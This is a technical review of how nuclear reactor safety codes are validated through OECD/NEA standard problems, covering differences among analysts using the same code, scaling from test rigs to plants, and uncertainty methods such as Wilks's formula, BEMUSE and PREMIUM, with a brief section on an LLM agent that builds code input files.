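Break flow was a source of large uncertainty in ISP-12 in 1982, a major difficulty in ISP-26 in 1990 and a problem in ISP-27. After ISP-26, the recommendation for similar exercises was to give participants the measured break flow as an input. In ISP-50, two decades later, the blind calculations still predicted break flow poorly.

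The BEMUSE participants recalculated LOFT L2-5 more than 20 years after the 1983 calculations, when the test data had long been public. Their peak temperatures still differed by up to 277 kelvin. Burtt and Crowton tabulated the times of the 1983 peaks but not their temperatures, so the exact change in the spread is unknown. However, such a wide range for a well-known test makes a large improvement in predicting peak temperature seem unlikely.

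There is also evidence that the codes improved. Aksan's review of five small-break exercises covers, among other subjects, progress in the codes' capabilities. A later version of RELAP5 predicted the main phenomena of the ISP-27 test with "sufficient accuracy", according to *Assessment of BETHSY Test 9.1.b Using RELAP5/MOD3*, though the code's users had access to the measurements. Codes that treat steam and water separately overcame the limitation that hampered RELAP4, and CFD made it possible to calculate local gas flows that older containment codes could not represent. The results of ISP-47 also prompted a decade of new experiments and modelling. Kelm and colleagues reviewed this work and the problems that remained.

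Codes now appear able to simulate many more processes, but the exercises do not establish that blind predictions have become steadily more accurate. Recent work has not yet settled the question. The NEA's 2025 report on the PKL J4.2 benchmark covers only one experiment. ISP-53 may allow a rough comparison with ISP-25, since both deal with water rising through a hot bundle, but ISP-25 had a surge of nitrogen and the blind part of ISP-53 has swollen rods.

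After ISP-39, participants thought it would be useful to revisit the same melt test later to see whether the codes had improved. This would keep the experiment constant, but the analysts would already know the results. It would be better for the same analysts to calculate a new blind test with both an old and a current version of their code.

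## Why analysts using the same code get different answers

Some of the spread among predictions remains even when the analysts use the same code. NEA's catalogue first records this for ISP-6, in 1978, when 12 institutions calculated how a tall vessel, two-thirds full of water at about 70 times atmospheric pressure, would lose its contents after a steam line broke. Participants with the same code got different results. The catalogue makes similar comments about later exercises, which used newer codes and more elaborate facilities:

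| Exercise | Type | Participation | Results with the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-6, steam-line rupture (1978) | Open | 12 institutions | Different |
| ISP-18, 1% break (1984) | Blind | 25 institutions | "Large user influence" |
| ISP-24, molten steel on concrete (1988) | Blind | 8 institutions | Differed considerably |
| ISP-26, 5% break (1990) | Open | 18 institutions | Depended significantly on the user's input |
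| ISP-25, surge of water driven by nitrogen (1991) | Blind, then open | 7 institutions | Wide scatter in the blind phase, even with similar versions |
| ISP-38, loss of cooling during a shutdown (1997) | Open | 24 submissions | Differed considerably |

Participants in ISP-6, ISP-26 and ISP-38 could see the measurements before they calculated, and their results still differed. Blind conditions therefore can't be the main reason analysts get different answers.

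The problem is older than the term "user effect", which, according to the University of Pisa's archive, comes from D'Auria's *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*, a note for a CSNI task group meeting in Paris in June 1990. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) gives the CSNI's definition of user effects as "any differences in calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications".

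This definition compares calculations with each other and not with the experiment, so two analysts who make the same mistake show no user effect. It also covers differences that no user chose, because the computer and compiler can change the results noticeably. According to the 1998 report, this was still true of very recent code versions. But the definition excludes part of the scatter in ISP-25, where some participants had similar but not identical versions of the code.

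### Eight places where analysts diverge

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists eight main sources of user effects. It illustrates seven with examples from standard problems and the other, which concerns components, with a separate code assessment. The list rarely includes an estimate of how much of the scatter a particular source caused.

1. **Nodalisation.** System codes are mostly one-dimensional, so the analyst has to turn a three-dimensional vessel into a network of pipes and decide how finely to divide it. In ISP-37, the aerosol test, the catalogue blames poor modelling choices, including nodalisation, for errors in the calculated temperatures.
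2. **Code options and model parameters.** Many codes offer several formulas for the same process. In ISP-24, an induction coil kept 200 kilograms of steel molten on a slab of concrete, and the test also involved 20 kilograms of zirconium. The catalogue attributes the differences between users of the same code to their choice of options.
3. **Characteristics of the whole system.** These include heat losses and small leaks of coolant past its intended path. In ISP-22, participants struggled to model the heat losses and the heat stored in some unusually massive parts of the facility.
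4. **Characteristics of components.** Users supply data for pumps, valves and the separators that remove water from steam, sometimes by extrapolating from smaller devices. In *Assessment of RELAP5/MOD 3.1 Using LSTF 10% Main Steam Line Break Test*, the analysts varied the flow resistance of the separator's drain line as one of their sensitivity studies.
5. **Initial and boundary conditions.** A calculation should settle into a steady state before the accident begins. If it is still drifting, the drift becomes part of the predicted accident. In ISP-3, participants were not even sure which starting conditions were correct.
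6. **Material and fluid properties.** After ISP-19, the discussion covered the gap between fuel and cladding, the law for how fast hot cladding stretches and the criterion for when it bursts.
7. **Time steps.** Codes adjust the time step automatically, but users can override it to get past a numerical difficulty. ISP-6 ended with a recommendation to study how the time step interacts with the nodalisation.
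8. **Input mistakes.** Several participants in ISP-15 found such mistakes only when they recalculated the test.

Nodalisation and time steps can change a result even if every physical input is correct. Suppose cold water enters a pipe full of hot water and needs 10 seconds to reach the far end. After 5 seconds, none of it should have arrived. But if a code treats each volume as completely mixed, a little cold water appears at the outlet almost at once. With the whole pipe as one volume, the share of cold water at the outlet after 5 seconds is:

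1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%

With five volumes it is 11%, and with ten it is 3%. More volumes are better here, but the calculation takes longer, and computing time was already excessive in ISP-18.

For the time step, suppose a hot piece of metal cools towards the temperature of the water around it. In the simplest explicit method, which calculates each step only from values at the start of that step, the temperature difference shrinks by the same factor every time:

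new difference = old difference × (1 − Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time step and τ is the time the metal takes to lose about 63% of the difference. If τ is 10 seconds, 37% of the difference should remain after 10 seconds. Steps of 1 second give 35%, and steps of 5 seconds give 25%. With steps longer than 20 seconds, the calculated difference grows instead of shrinking. Real codes use much shorter steps, but they also simulate processes that are much faster.

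### Holding the analyst constant

Participants usually differ in many inputs at once, so comparing their results can't show which input mattered. In ISP-26, the host, the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute (JAERI), ran its own calculations to look for the causes of the differences. The experiment had simulated a break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return coolant to the reactor vessel, with high-pressure injection unavailable. JAERI ran it in its LSTF facility, which had 1,064 heated rods and 1/48 of the volume of a pressurised-water reactor.

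The participants' calculations reproduced the main events, but not how far the water level in the core dropped or how hot the rods became. They put the water in the wrong parts of the system. Most participants used RELAP5/MOD2, so JAERI ran sensitivity calculations to find out why their results differed. According to NEA, the main weakness was the code's model of interfacial drag (the force with which steam pulls water along) at the break and at the junctions between volumes. According to the catalogue, this weakness acted together with the participants' nodalisations, the ways they divided the system into volumes.

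Drag determines how much water the steam carries through each junction, and the user decides where the junctions are. If the code's drag formula were accurate, two sensible layouts should give similar results. With a poor formula, the layout affects where the water ends up, so the differences between users' results come partly from the code.

JAERI's approach provides better evidence than a comparison of submissions, because one team can change a single input and keep the rest fixed. However, the catalogue does not report how much of the scatter JAERI could explain.

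### Six users and five codes

A European study looked more closely at the users' choices, using test A2-77A on LOBI, the facility in Ispra that had also provided the experiment for ISP-18. D'Auria and Galassi (1992) describe the test in *Relevant Results Obtained in the Analysis of LOBI/MOD2 Natural Circulation Experiment A2-77A*. The pumps were off, and the heaters supplied a constant 183 kilowatts, about 3.5% of full power. The operators drained between 1% and 3% of the water at a time, then waited for the flow to settle. At first, liquid circulated through the loops. Later, steam and water circulated together, and finally steam rose to the steam generators, condensed and ran back. The test ended when the top of the core dried out, with 52% of the water left.

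This kind of test is sensitive to details that hardly matter when the pumps are running. While the loop is full of liquid, a rough balance shows why. The force that drives the flow is proportional to the temperature rise across the core, which is proportional to Q/W, where Q is the power and W the flow. The resistance is proportional to K·W², where K is the total loss coefficient. Setting the two equal gives:

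W ∝ (Q/K)^(1/3)

Doubling K reduces the flow by 21%. Heat losses matter too, because the total power is so small. An analyst who assumes losses of 40 kilowatts instead of 20 leaves 143 kilowatts for the steam generators to remove instead of 163. D'Auria and Galassi also warn that the slow flow and small temperature differences made it hard for the codes to reach a steady state.

The six users were in Grenoble, Paris, Pisa, Garching, Ispra and Winfrith. D'Auria and Galassi compared the number of volumes each chose, the loss coefficient where the main loop joins the vessel, the assumed heat losses and the steady state each reached. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* reports on the whole study and emphasises how the choice of nodalisation influenced the predictions. It also identifies a few weaknesses in the codes' models and uncertainties in the measurements.

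One difficulty with the data was a small, continuous leak that nobody could see during the test. The experimenters estimated how much water had been lost by refilling the system afterwards. Without this correction, every analyst's model would have had too much water, which matters in a test of how circulation depends on the amount of water.

The study is good evidence that competent laboratories build different models of the same facility, but much weaker evidence of the size of the user effect. The six users made six calculations with five codes, so only one pair of calculations used the same code. Under the CSNI's definition, only that pair can show a user effect. Differences between any other two calculations combine the effects of user and code.

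An exercise with more users per code would be more informative. *International benchmark study of advanced thermal hydraulic safety analysis codes* (Hainoun, Doval and colleagues, 2014), part of an IAEA project, compared calculations of a loss of coolant flow at IEA-R1, a 5-megawatt research reactor in Brazil. One aim was to identify user effects, and teams from Argentina, Greece, South Korea and Syria used RELAP5 independently. But they did not all use the same version, since Argentina had 3.2 and Greece had 3.3. Across all the codes, calculated peak cladding temperatures differed from the measurements by 7% to 20%, a range that combines differences between codes with differences between users.

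In *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*, Aksan, D'Auria and Städtke (1993) reviewed several case studies and concluded that the term "user effect" hid other causes. They also noted that none of the methods then available for judging a code's accuracy and uncertainty directly addressed the user's influence. The 1998 report, drawing on a 1995 CSNI study, goes further, calling users' effect on the predictions "dominant". That may be true of some exercises, but the report gives no figures to support it, and JAERI's results suggest that the user's effect can't be cleanly separated from the code's.

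### Inexperience, manuals, codes and data

Inexperience explains some of the scatter. In ISP-23, on a pipe rupture in a large containment, prediction quality was related to participants' experience with similar tasks. The 1998 report also mentions a growing number of users who could run system codes but did not understand the codes' limitations. An analyst could get a code working within days and build a crude power plant model within weeks, which the report discourages.

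But inexperience can't be the whole explanation. The six users in the LOBI study made different choices even though they worked at established research centres, including one in Grenoble, where the French code CATHARE was developed.

Vague manuals are a plausible cause of these differences because they leave each analyst to invent a method. The organisers of ISP-18 saw a clear need for detailed user guidelines, and ISP-36 ended with a similar request about ten years later. However, the exercises did not compare analysts with good guidelines to analysts with poor ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency believes guidelines can reduce mistakes but not replace training and experience.

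There is stronger evidence that the codes leave too much to the user. In ISP-24 the differences came from the choice of options, and in ISP-25 some participants used various options to work around the code's difficulty with nitrogen. According to the 1998 report, many standard problems showed that a new generation of codes had not drastically reduced the user effect, although many experts had expected it to.

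Poor facility data also causes scatter, but only when analysts can interpret it differently. Each analyst has to guess a missing value, whereas a wrong value given to everyone shifts the results together, as in ISP-28. The 1998 report lists incomplete facility information and poorly defined error bands among the reasons for user effects.

ISP-38 is the best test of this explanation. The exercise simulated a loss of cooling while a reactor was shut down and partly drained, with the system open to the atmosphere. The data had passed extensive consistency checks, yet calculations with the same code version still differed considerably, so good data are not enough to remove the user effect. The workshop after ISP-24 also confirmed that the data from that exercise were reliable.

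ISP-38 also supports the idea that weak models make user effects worse. Developers had not designed the codes for such low pressures, and some formulas came from high-pressure experiments. Participants relied on nodalisations that had worked well at high pressure. Analysts who apply a code to unfamiliar conditions have fewer proven practices to follow and so more reason to improvise.

### When skill hides a fault in the code

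Experienced analysts often know where a code goes wrong and compensate for it in the input, so their results are not necessarily the best evidence of what the code can do. The 1998 report says analysts had traditionally done this with local pressure losses, break-flow multipliers and other "dials".

Suppose a code overestimates the break flow by 25%. A beginner leaves the flow multiplier at 1 and gets a flow 25% too high. An expert sets it to 0.8 and gets the right answer, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The difference comes from a fault in the code, but it appears in the exercise as a large user effect, and the organisers may conclude that the beginner needs training. If the developers later correct the fault and the expert keeps the old multiplier, the expert's flow will be 20% too low.

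Compensation can be legitimate, because a safety analyst needs the best available prediction, and a code adjusted on the basis of many independent tests may be more reliable than an uncorrected one. But the exercise then validates only the combination of code and adjustment. The adjustment also needs a physical justification and has to work in tests that the analyst did not use to choose it. Otherwise it is tuning, which the 1998 report says leads to "the right answer for the wrong reasons".

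This makes the finding from ISP-23 harder to interpret. Experienced participants may have understood the physics better, or, as in CASP-2, they may have known which settings worked in similar containment tests.

### What the CSNI recommended

The CSNI's 1998 report combined a survey of earlier work with a questionnaire answered by 11 organisations from eight countries, including regulators, reactor vendors and research institutes. Its authors accepted that nobody could eliminate user effects completely. Their 15 recommendations fall into three groups:

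- Six concern organisation and responsibilities. For example, the people who review and approve an analysis should have the authority, competence and time to do it properly.
- Five concern competence. Organisations should train their staff and give them complete documentation of the code. Analysts should run sensitivity and uncertainty studies, and should know how to show that a code is adequate for a new type of problem.
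- Four concern checks. They include audits, monitoring for quality failures, and a code output that shows whether the total mass and energy balance.

Most of this is general quality management, but the body of the report gives more specific advice. An independent engineer should check the calculations behind the input, and the records should be detailed enough to trace every number in the model to its origin. Analysts should use a fixed version of the code and justify any departure from its guidelines.

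The report also favours preprocessors, programs that help the analyst build the input and check it for errors. A preprocessor can compare elevations, wall areas and masses with the known dimensions of the plant and reject inconsistent options. The organisations that answered the questionnaire generally recommended such programs but cautioned against depending on them. A preprocessor can detect a wrong pipe volume, but it may not be able to determine which of two reasonable nodalisations will give the better prediction.

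According to the report, the greatest long-term benefit should come from better codes, with more accurate physical models, automatic refinement of the nodalisation and multidimensional treatment of important components. This fits the evidence from ISP-26. If a code refined its own volumes until the result stopped changing, users would have one less decision to make. Refinement would not correct a poor drag formula, however, and the result can still converge on the wrong answer.

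Some researchers had already tried to standardise the work. In *Qualification process of Lobi/mod2 nodalization for Relap5/mod2 code (Steady State Level)*, D'Auria (1991) set criteria for building a model of LOBI and limits on how far its steady state could differ from the facility's. Kovtonyuk, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Pisa, developed reference data sets and an engineering handbook for models of the same facility, and described the resulting simulations as excellent. This is evidence that a careful procedure can produce a good model, but showing that it reduces the user effect would require several analysts to follow it separately and get similar results.

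### Whether the remedies worked

The 1998 report concludes that training, preprocessors and programs for analysing the output had been "found effective" in reducing the user effect, but it gives no measurement of the reduction. The conclusion is based on the experience of organisations that already used these methods. Their experience is useful evidence, but it could easily make the conclusion too optimistic.

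Training expanded. The CSNI held a seminar in 2004 to pass on what it had learned, and further seminars in 2008, 2012 and 2016. *User effect on code application and qualification needs* (D'Auria and Bousbia Salah, 2004) was a lecture for the first seminar. A separate training series, 3D S.UN.COP, ran seven times between 2003 and early 2007. The last of these had 26 participants from 12 countries, and about 30 scientists helped organise and teach it, according to *The 'Code-User Effect' and the International Training Program in Support of Safety Analysis* (D'Auria, 2007). Participants who solved the assigned problems received a certificate.

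An examination like this shows that analysts can use a code competently, but not whether they would now agree with one another on a new problem. The organisers could have tested that by having half the participants calculate an unfamiliar experiment before the course and the other half afterwards, all with the same code version. With 13 people in each group and normally distributed errors, halving the standard deviation would be fairly convincing, because the variance ratio would be 4 and chance alone would produce a ratio above about 2.7 in that direction only one time in 20. With five people in each group, the threshold would be about 6.4, so a halving could be luck.

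The problems that the recommendations were meant to prevent were still present in ISP-50, more than ten years later. Participants made input mistakes, and their models ranged from around 100 volumes to more than 800. About half of the models had the wrong amount of water, which a simple preprocessor could have detected. This does not show that the recommendations failed, because the results might have been worse without them.

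Standardising the inputs has also had mixed results. Participants in ISP-20 altered the plant model they had all been given, and using agreed rate constants in ISP-41 helped only slightly.

Measuring success by agreement alone is also risky. If a training course teaches everyone the same nodalisation, the spread of results will shrink whether or not that nodalisation is right. A regulator who looks only at the spread would then have too much confidence in the analyses. Organisers should therefore report both the spread among users of one code and their average error against the measurements, to show whether a remedy has made the analysts more accurate or only more consistent.

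### Letting software build the model

*AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on a large language model that reads design reports, diagrams and spreadsheets and writes input files for SAM, a system code for advanced reactors. Preparing these files by hand can take days or weeks.

They tested the agent on four cases, from a single pipe of liquid sodium to the main cooling loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment. In the first two cases, it used every value supplied in spreadsheets (30 and 49 values, respectively). When it had to find information in PDF text, it extracted about 88% of what it needed. The agent labels any value it assumes and writes an intermediate file that an engineer can correct before the agent creates the final input.

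These features address two of the known causes of user effects, copying mistakes and undocumented guesses. The labels could be especially useful in a standard problem because the host could see at once where participants had filled gaps differently. But the agent also has instructions to infer missing boundary conditions and solver settings from good engineering practice. Human analysts do the same, which is one of the main reasons their models diverge.

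Abulawi and colleagues checked that the models ran and behaved as expected. In the molten-salt loop, for example, the fuel salt warmed in the core and cooled in the heat exchanger. *PHITSBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written input to the radiation code PHITS, also scores the input files by running them. These checks are a sensible first test, but participants in standard problems have long submitted models that ran and followed the general course of the accident, yet gave different water levels or fuel temperatures.

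Neither kind of test measures the user effect. Measuring it would require several analysts to each build one model by hand and one with the agent, from the same specification for an experiment with unpublished results. The organisers could then compare the spread and error of the two sets. They should also run the agent several times on identical documents, since it may make different assumptions each time. If all the analysts use the same agent, close agreement may only mean that they share its assumptions, so comparing the results with measurements would matter even more than it does now.

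## From a test-facility prediction to a claim about a power plant

Even perfect agreement among analysts would not show that a code matching test-rig results can also predict how a power plant behaves. NEA's catalogue warns against drawing that conclusion from ISP-7, in which nine institutions predicted how water would flood a single hot tube.

The experiment was too simple to support a claim about a power plant. The tube stood in a vacuum chamber behind a reflecting shield, which limited its heat losses, and water entered at a constant rate and pressure of about three atmospheres. In a reactor, water rises between thousands of rods, and the steam it produces pushes back and slows the flooding. This difference can also make criticism of a code unfair. RELAP4's rod-bundle formulas failed in the tube, but a reactor core consists of rod bundles, so the failure is weak evidence about how RELAP4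 would perform for a plant.

### What changes with size

Many integral facilities keep the plant's full height and shrink everything sideways. If the volume is 1/N of the plant's, the pipe diameters shrink by √N, and so does the wall area through which heat escapes. The heating power shrinks by N. With the same insulation and temperatures, this gives:

(heat loss / power) in the model = √N × (heat loss / power) in the plant

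For PKL, N is 134 in the catalogue's entry for ISP-10 and 145 in another NEA description, so √N is about 12 either way. If a plant lost 1% of its decay heat through the walls, the model would lose about 12%. A host can add heating power to compensate, as KAERI did, but the extra heat enters only in the core, while the losses occur all around the system. A code therefore has to model heat losses well to match the test, although they hardly matter in the plant.

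Model containments have a similar problem. The Frankfurt building used for CASP-1 had about 2.4 square metres of surface for each cubic metre of space, while commercial containments have about 0.9. Steam condenses on those surfaces, so an error in a code's condensation formula affects the calculated pressure more for the test building than for a commercial plant.

Reducing the height changes the timing. Gravity moves water through half the height in 1/√2 of the time, so an event that takes 100 seconds in the APR1400 should take about 71 seconds in ATLAS. Heat conduction through a rod of normal thickness does not speed up by the same factor.

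Some processes are missing from the test altogether. NEA's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) found that the inputs with the most influence on peak temperature in a large break are those that determine how much energy the fuel stores, such as the conductivity of the pellets. Except at LOFT, integral tests leave out this influence because their electric heaters contain no uranium pellets.

The shape of the vessel also matters. In a plant's wide downcomer, emergency water can fall on one side while steam rises on the other, but in a narrow gap both have to flow through the same space. Data from UPTF, a full-size German facility, cover this process, but the French atomic energy commission (CEA) and the Swiss institute PSI excluded them when they analysed LOFT because the scales were so different. That was sensible for LOFT, but it means that error estimates suited to LOFT can't simply be applied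 to a plant.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a user who applies a code's formulas outside the range of the data they are based on must show that the data scale up.

### Repeating an accident at another scale

Researchers can investigate the effect of size with a counterpart test, which reproduces the same accident as closely as possible in a facility of a different scale. In ISP-8, the American hosts repeated a test from LOFT, which had 1/50 of a plant's volume, in Semiscale, which had 1/2,000. They increased the flow resistance of Semiscale's steam generator so that it would compare better with LOFT. This made the effect of size easier to isolate, but it also meant that Semiscale represented LOFT instead of a plant.

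More recently, experimenters simulated the same break, equal to 13% of a cold leg's cross-section, in both ATLAS and LSTF. An NRC report compares TRACE code calculations of the two tests.

If a code's errors are about the same at every scale, we can reasonably expect similar errors in a plant. But the step from the largest test facility to a plant is usually larger than the steps between facilities. Volume grows by a factor of about nine from SPES (1/427 scale) to LSTF (1/48), and by a factor of 48 from LSTF to a plant. Records from real accidents could be used to test a code at full scale, but those from Doel-2, used in ISP-20, were too poor for this.

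### When the tests have shaped the code

No single experiment covers a whole accident, so the CSNI has drawn up validation matrices, which list experiments that together cover the processes a code has to reproduce. Standard problems are among the important entries. The NEA keeps the data in its Data Bank so that people other than a code's developers can check the code. The matrices also show which processes lack a good experiment, and the code's accuracy for those processes is unknown.

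The drawback of these tests is that they are well known. Developers can fit formulas to the published data, find a nodalisation that reproduces the results and rerun the same experiments with each new version. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned in 1998 that developers may change the nodalisation of the parts that most influence an accident without assessing the effect on other applications. Good agreement with a familiar test may therefore reflect years of adjustment.

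Rerunning a test that the developers or the analyst already used shows whether a new version of the code has broken something that used to work, but it underestimates how far off the code could be in a plant. Estimates of that error should come from experiments that neither of them used, preferably in a blind exercise.

### Putting a band around the prediction

Because nobody can measure the accident in the plant, analysts calculate a range for the result as well as a best estimate, an approach called "best estimate plus uncertainty". Its first demonstration, in 1989, used an American method called CSAU. The analysts reduced the uncertain inputs to fewer than ten and ran the code TRAC about 100 times. They then fitted a polynomial to the results and evaluated it around 50,000 times with random inputs.

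In 1994 GRS, Germany's technical safety organisation, proposed a simpler method, which is now very common. The analyst:

1. lists the uncertain inputs, such as the conductivity of the fuel, the heat transfer formulas and the pressure in the emergency tanks;
2. gives each one a range and a probability distribution, based on experiments, literature or expert judgement;
3. draws a random value for every input and runs the code;
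4. repeats this with new random values;
5. takes the highest peak temperature from all the runs as the upper limit.

A formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs. Suppose that 95% of all the results the code could produce from these inputs lie below a temperature T. Any one run then has a 0.95 chance of falling below T, and the chance that all n runs do so is 0.95ⁿ. In that case even the highest result is too low to serve as an upper limit. The chance that at least one run reaches T is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and analysts usually require this to be at least 95%:

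1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So 59 runs are enough, while 58 would give a confidence of 94.9%. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so varying 60 inputs takes no more runs than varying ten. With 93 runs an analyst can use the second-highest result, and with 124 the third-highest.

The limit from 59 runs varies widely by chance. KAERI calculated the LOFT test 3,500 times and divided the results into groups of 59. The highest value of the first temperature peak varied by roughly 200 kelvin between groups. CEA found a variation of about 150 kelvin in a similar test with 1,003 runs. When KAERI used groups of 93 and took the second-highest value, the variation halved.

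This scatter also allows an analyst to cheat by making five sets of 59 runs and reporting only the lowest limit. The chance that this limit is too low is about 22%, compared with 5% for a single set. A regulator could prevent this by asking the analyst to fix the number of runs and the starting point of the random number generator in advance.

Crashed runs are a further difficulty because they might have produced the highest temperatures. In PSI's calculation of an American power plant, four of 120 runs crashed. The other 116 exceed the 93 that the rule requires, but the cautious approach is to assume that the four crashed runs would have given the highest temperatures. The highest surviving result then counts as the fifth-highest, which requires 181 runs. An analyst can avoid the extra runs by showing that the temperature had already peaked before the crash. GRS (2025) reports that it has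 added guidance on Wilks's formula, sample sizes and crashes to the validation manual of its code ATHLET.

### What the bound leaves out

The 95% applies to the results a particular code would produce from particular input ranges. It is not a 95% probability that the plant will stay below the limit.

Suppose that with correct input ranges the code's results would follow a bell curve centred on 1,200 kelvin with a standard deviation of 40. Then 95% of them would lie below 1,266 kelvin. An analyst who makes every range half as wide as it should be gets a standard deviation of about 20, and the highest of 59 runs, which serves as the limit, is typically about 1,246 kelvin. This is too low, even though the analyst followed the rule. With more runs, the limit set by the rule would fall further, towards 1,233 kelvin, the 95% point of the narrower curve.

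An error in the code can shift the whole uncertainty band. If a missing process makes every result 100 kelvin too low, varying the inputs will not reveal it. NEA says that an uncertainty analysis "cannot compensate for code deficiencies". According to a workshop paper in NEA (2013), the usual methods do not explicitly assess numerical questions such as resolution and convergence. The band can therefore also leave out the effects of nodalisation, one of the main sources of user effects.

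The University of Pisa developed a different method, which does not require the analyst to choose input ranges. It collects the differences between calculations and many earlier experiments and assumes that a plant calculation will have errors of similar size. These errors include those caused by faults in the code's physics, provided that the faults showed up in the experiments. But whether errors carry over from small facilities to a plant is the point in doubt, and the method gives no confidence level. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) reports that other organisations did not use the method because of the effort needed to build the database, and that only Pisa had built one.

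### Five methods and one small break

The CSNI first compared such methods in the Uncertainty Methods Study, which began in 1996. The participants analysed LSTF test SB-CL-18, a 5% cold-leg break without high-pressure injection. ISP-26 used the same facility, with the same break and failed injection, so it was almost certainly based on the same experiment.

GRS, the French institute IRSN and the Spanish company ENUSA used statistical methods. Britain's AEA Technology set ranges for the inputs and left the analyst to combine values from those ranges without statistics. Pisa extrapolated from errors in earlier tests. Together the five groups made about 340 runs.

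The calculated ranges enclosed the measurements. The ranges were similar for pressure and the amount of water in the cooling system, but differed significantly for the temperature of the hottest rod. NEA attributes the differences among the methods that varied inputs mainly to the accuracy of each team's starting calculation, its model of the facility and its input ranges. Pisa's results also differed between two codes, possibly because it used ten experiments for RELAP and only five for CATHARE.

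Enclosing the measurements was a modest success, because ISP-26 had been an open exercise with data already available, and any band will enclose the data if it is wide enough. The differences in rod temperature were more informative, because they showed that the choice of method and how a team applied it could change the safety margin.

### From LOFT to a full-size plant

BEMUSE, which ran from 2004 to 2010, was a larger comparison. The participants first recalculated LOFT L2-5, the test from ISP-13, and put uncertainty bands around their results. They then calculated a large break at Zion, an American plant with four coolant loops, and put uncertainty bands around those results too.

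The recalculated LOFT results differed less from one another than the original ISP-13 results did. The NEA attributes this to better codes and especially to better analysis techniques. This is some evidence of progress, but most of the ISP-13 calculations had been blind and the recalculations were not.

| | LOFT | Zion |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses compared | 10 | 14 |
| Uncertain inputs per statistical analysis | 13 to 64 | 17 to 55 |
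| Runs per statistical analysis | 59 to 150 | 93 to 300 |
| Largest difference between best estimates of the maximum temperature | 151 K | 141 K |
| Largest difference between upper limits for it | 155 K | 221 K |
| Distance from best estimate to upper limit, for peak temperatures | 28 to 207 K | 53 to 239 K |

For LOFT, eight of the ten bands enclosed the measured cladding temperatures and the time when water had cooled the whole core again. The Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) missed the first temperature peak because its best estimate was high and its band was narrow. PSI missed the second peak because its best estimate was low and its upper bound was only slightly above that estimate.

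The results were worse for when the emergency tanks began to inject. Four of the ten upper limits were earlier than the measured time. If each band had a 10% chance of missing the measured time and the errors were independent, four or more misses would occur only about once in 80 exercises. The errors were not fully independent, since some teams shared a code, but the result still suggests several bands were too narrow. The misses are more surprising because the participants could look up the measured time.

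There was no measurement for Zion, so the organisers could check only whether the participants agreed with one another. They recommended a common list of 20 uncertain inputs with fixed ranges, such as 8% either way for the power after shutdown and 15% for the pressure in the containment. The participants' best estimates varied slightly less than they had for LOFT, but their upper limits varied more.

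One reason was that three participants varied only inputs from the common list and ignored uncertainty in the formulas of their codes. One of them, the Japanese organisation JNES, put its upper limit only 53 kelvin above its best estimate. A Czech team, NRI-2, varied 44 inputs and put its limit 239 kelvin above its best estimate. Leaving out a source of uncertainty usually lowers the upper limit, which makes the plant look safer.

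All the bands for the maximum temperature overlapped only between 1,221 and 1,238 kelvin, and no single value lay within every band for either of the two separate temperature peaks. Each band had a 10% chance of missing the true value, so one or two misses among 14 bands would be normal. The bands for the first peak overlap if two participants are left out, and those for the second overlap if JNES is left out. The omission of code uncertainties is better evidence than the lack of overlap that something was wrong with the analyses.

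### Judgement moves to the width of the band

Analysts use their judgement to make a prediction in a standard problem, and in BEMUSE they also had to judge how wrong that prediction might be. The NEA found that even users of the same code chose different uncertainty ranges for its formulas, mostly by engineering judgement. Some ranges for important inputs were too narrow because participants had relied on expert opinion without enough experience from validating the code.

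Kovtonyuk (2014), in *Development of Methodology for Evaluation of Uncertainties of System Thermal-Hydraulic Codes' Input*, calls this the "uncertainty methodology user effect". It adds to the ordinary user effect, because the uncertainty band starts from a best estimate that already depends on the analyst.

Prescribing the input ranges would solve only part of the problem, because teams such as GRS and UPC would still have calculated different bands. When the BEMUSE participants reduced the peak power of the fuel rods by the same amount, the calculated temperature at Zion fell by 108 kelvin for GRS but by only 5 kelvin for UPC. Both teams had divided the core into two channels with 18 axial sections each, but they used different codes. NEA suggests that differences in the heat transfer models or in other input choices could explain the gap.

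The NEA concluded that the best estimate and the input ranges matter more than the number of runs. The LOFT results alone do not establish this, because results varied by 150 to 200 kelvin between groups of 59 runs, about as much as they differed between participants. The Zion results support the conclusion better, because every statistical analysis used at least 93 runs and the upper limits still differed more than they had for LOFT.

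NEA also judged the methods mature enough for licensing, but observed that some participants had not mastered them very well. These statements are consistent if "mature" refers to the procedure. But a regulator receives one team's application of the procedure, so the team's competence matters as much as the method. The main advantage of these methods over a best estimate alone is that the analyst lists the assumptions, so a reviewer can ask why one input has a 10% allowance and another has none.

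### Deriving the ranges from experiments

The obvious response to BEMUSE was to replace judgement with data where possible. Analysts can work backwards from experiments to estimate the errors in a code's formulas, which is known as inverse uncertainty quantification. Suppose a code best matches four tests when the analyst multiplies its heat transfer formula by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 respectively. The analyst could reasonably start with a range of 0.8 to 1.3, although four tests are too few to show how likely the extremes are.

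The NEA's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark*, published in 2017, reports on an exercise of this kind. PREMIUM focused on reflooding and had five phases. Participants described their methods, then used a test from the German FEBA programme to identify the formulas that most affected the result. They derived uncertainty ranges for those formulas from FEBA and the related SEFLEX experiments, then checked the ranges in a validation phase.

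Kovtonyuk, a PREMIUM participant, developed a method based on the Fourier accuracy score. He used FEBA data to derive ranges for formulas in RELAP5 and CATHARE, then tested the ranges in calculations of other reflooding experiments, including some from the French PERICLES facility and from ACHILLES, the facility used for ISP-25. Most of the resulting bands enclosed the measured peak temperature. Testing the ranges on other experiments is much better than testing them on the data used to derive them, though all of these experiments were small compared with a reactor core.

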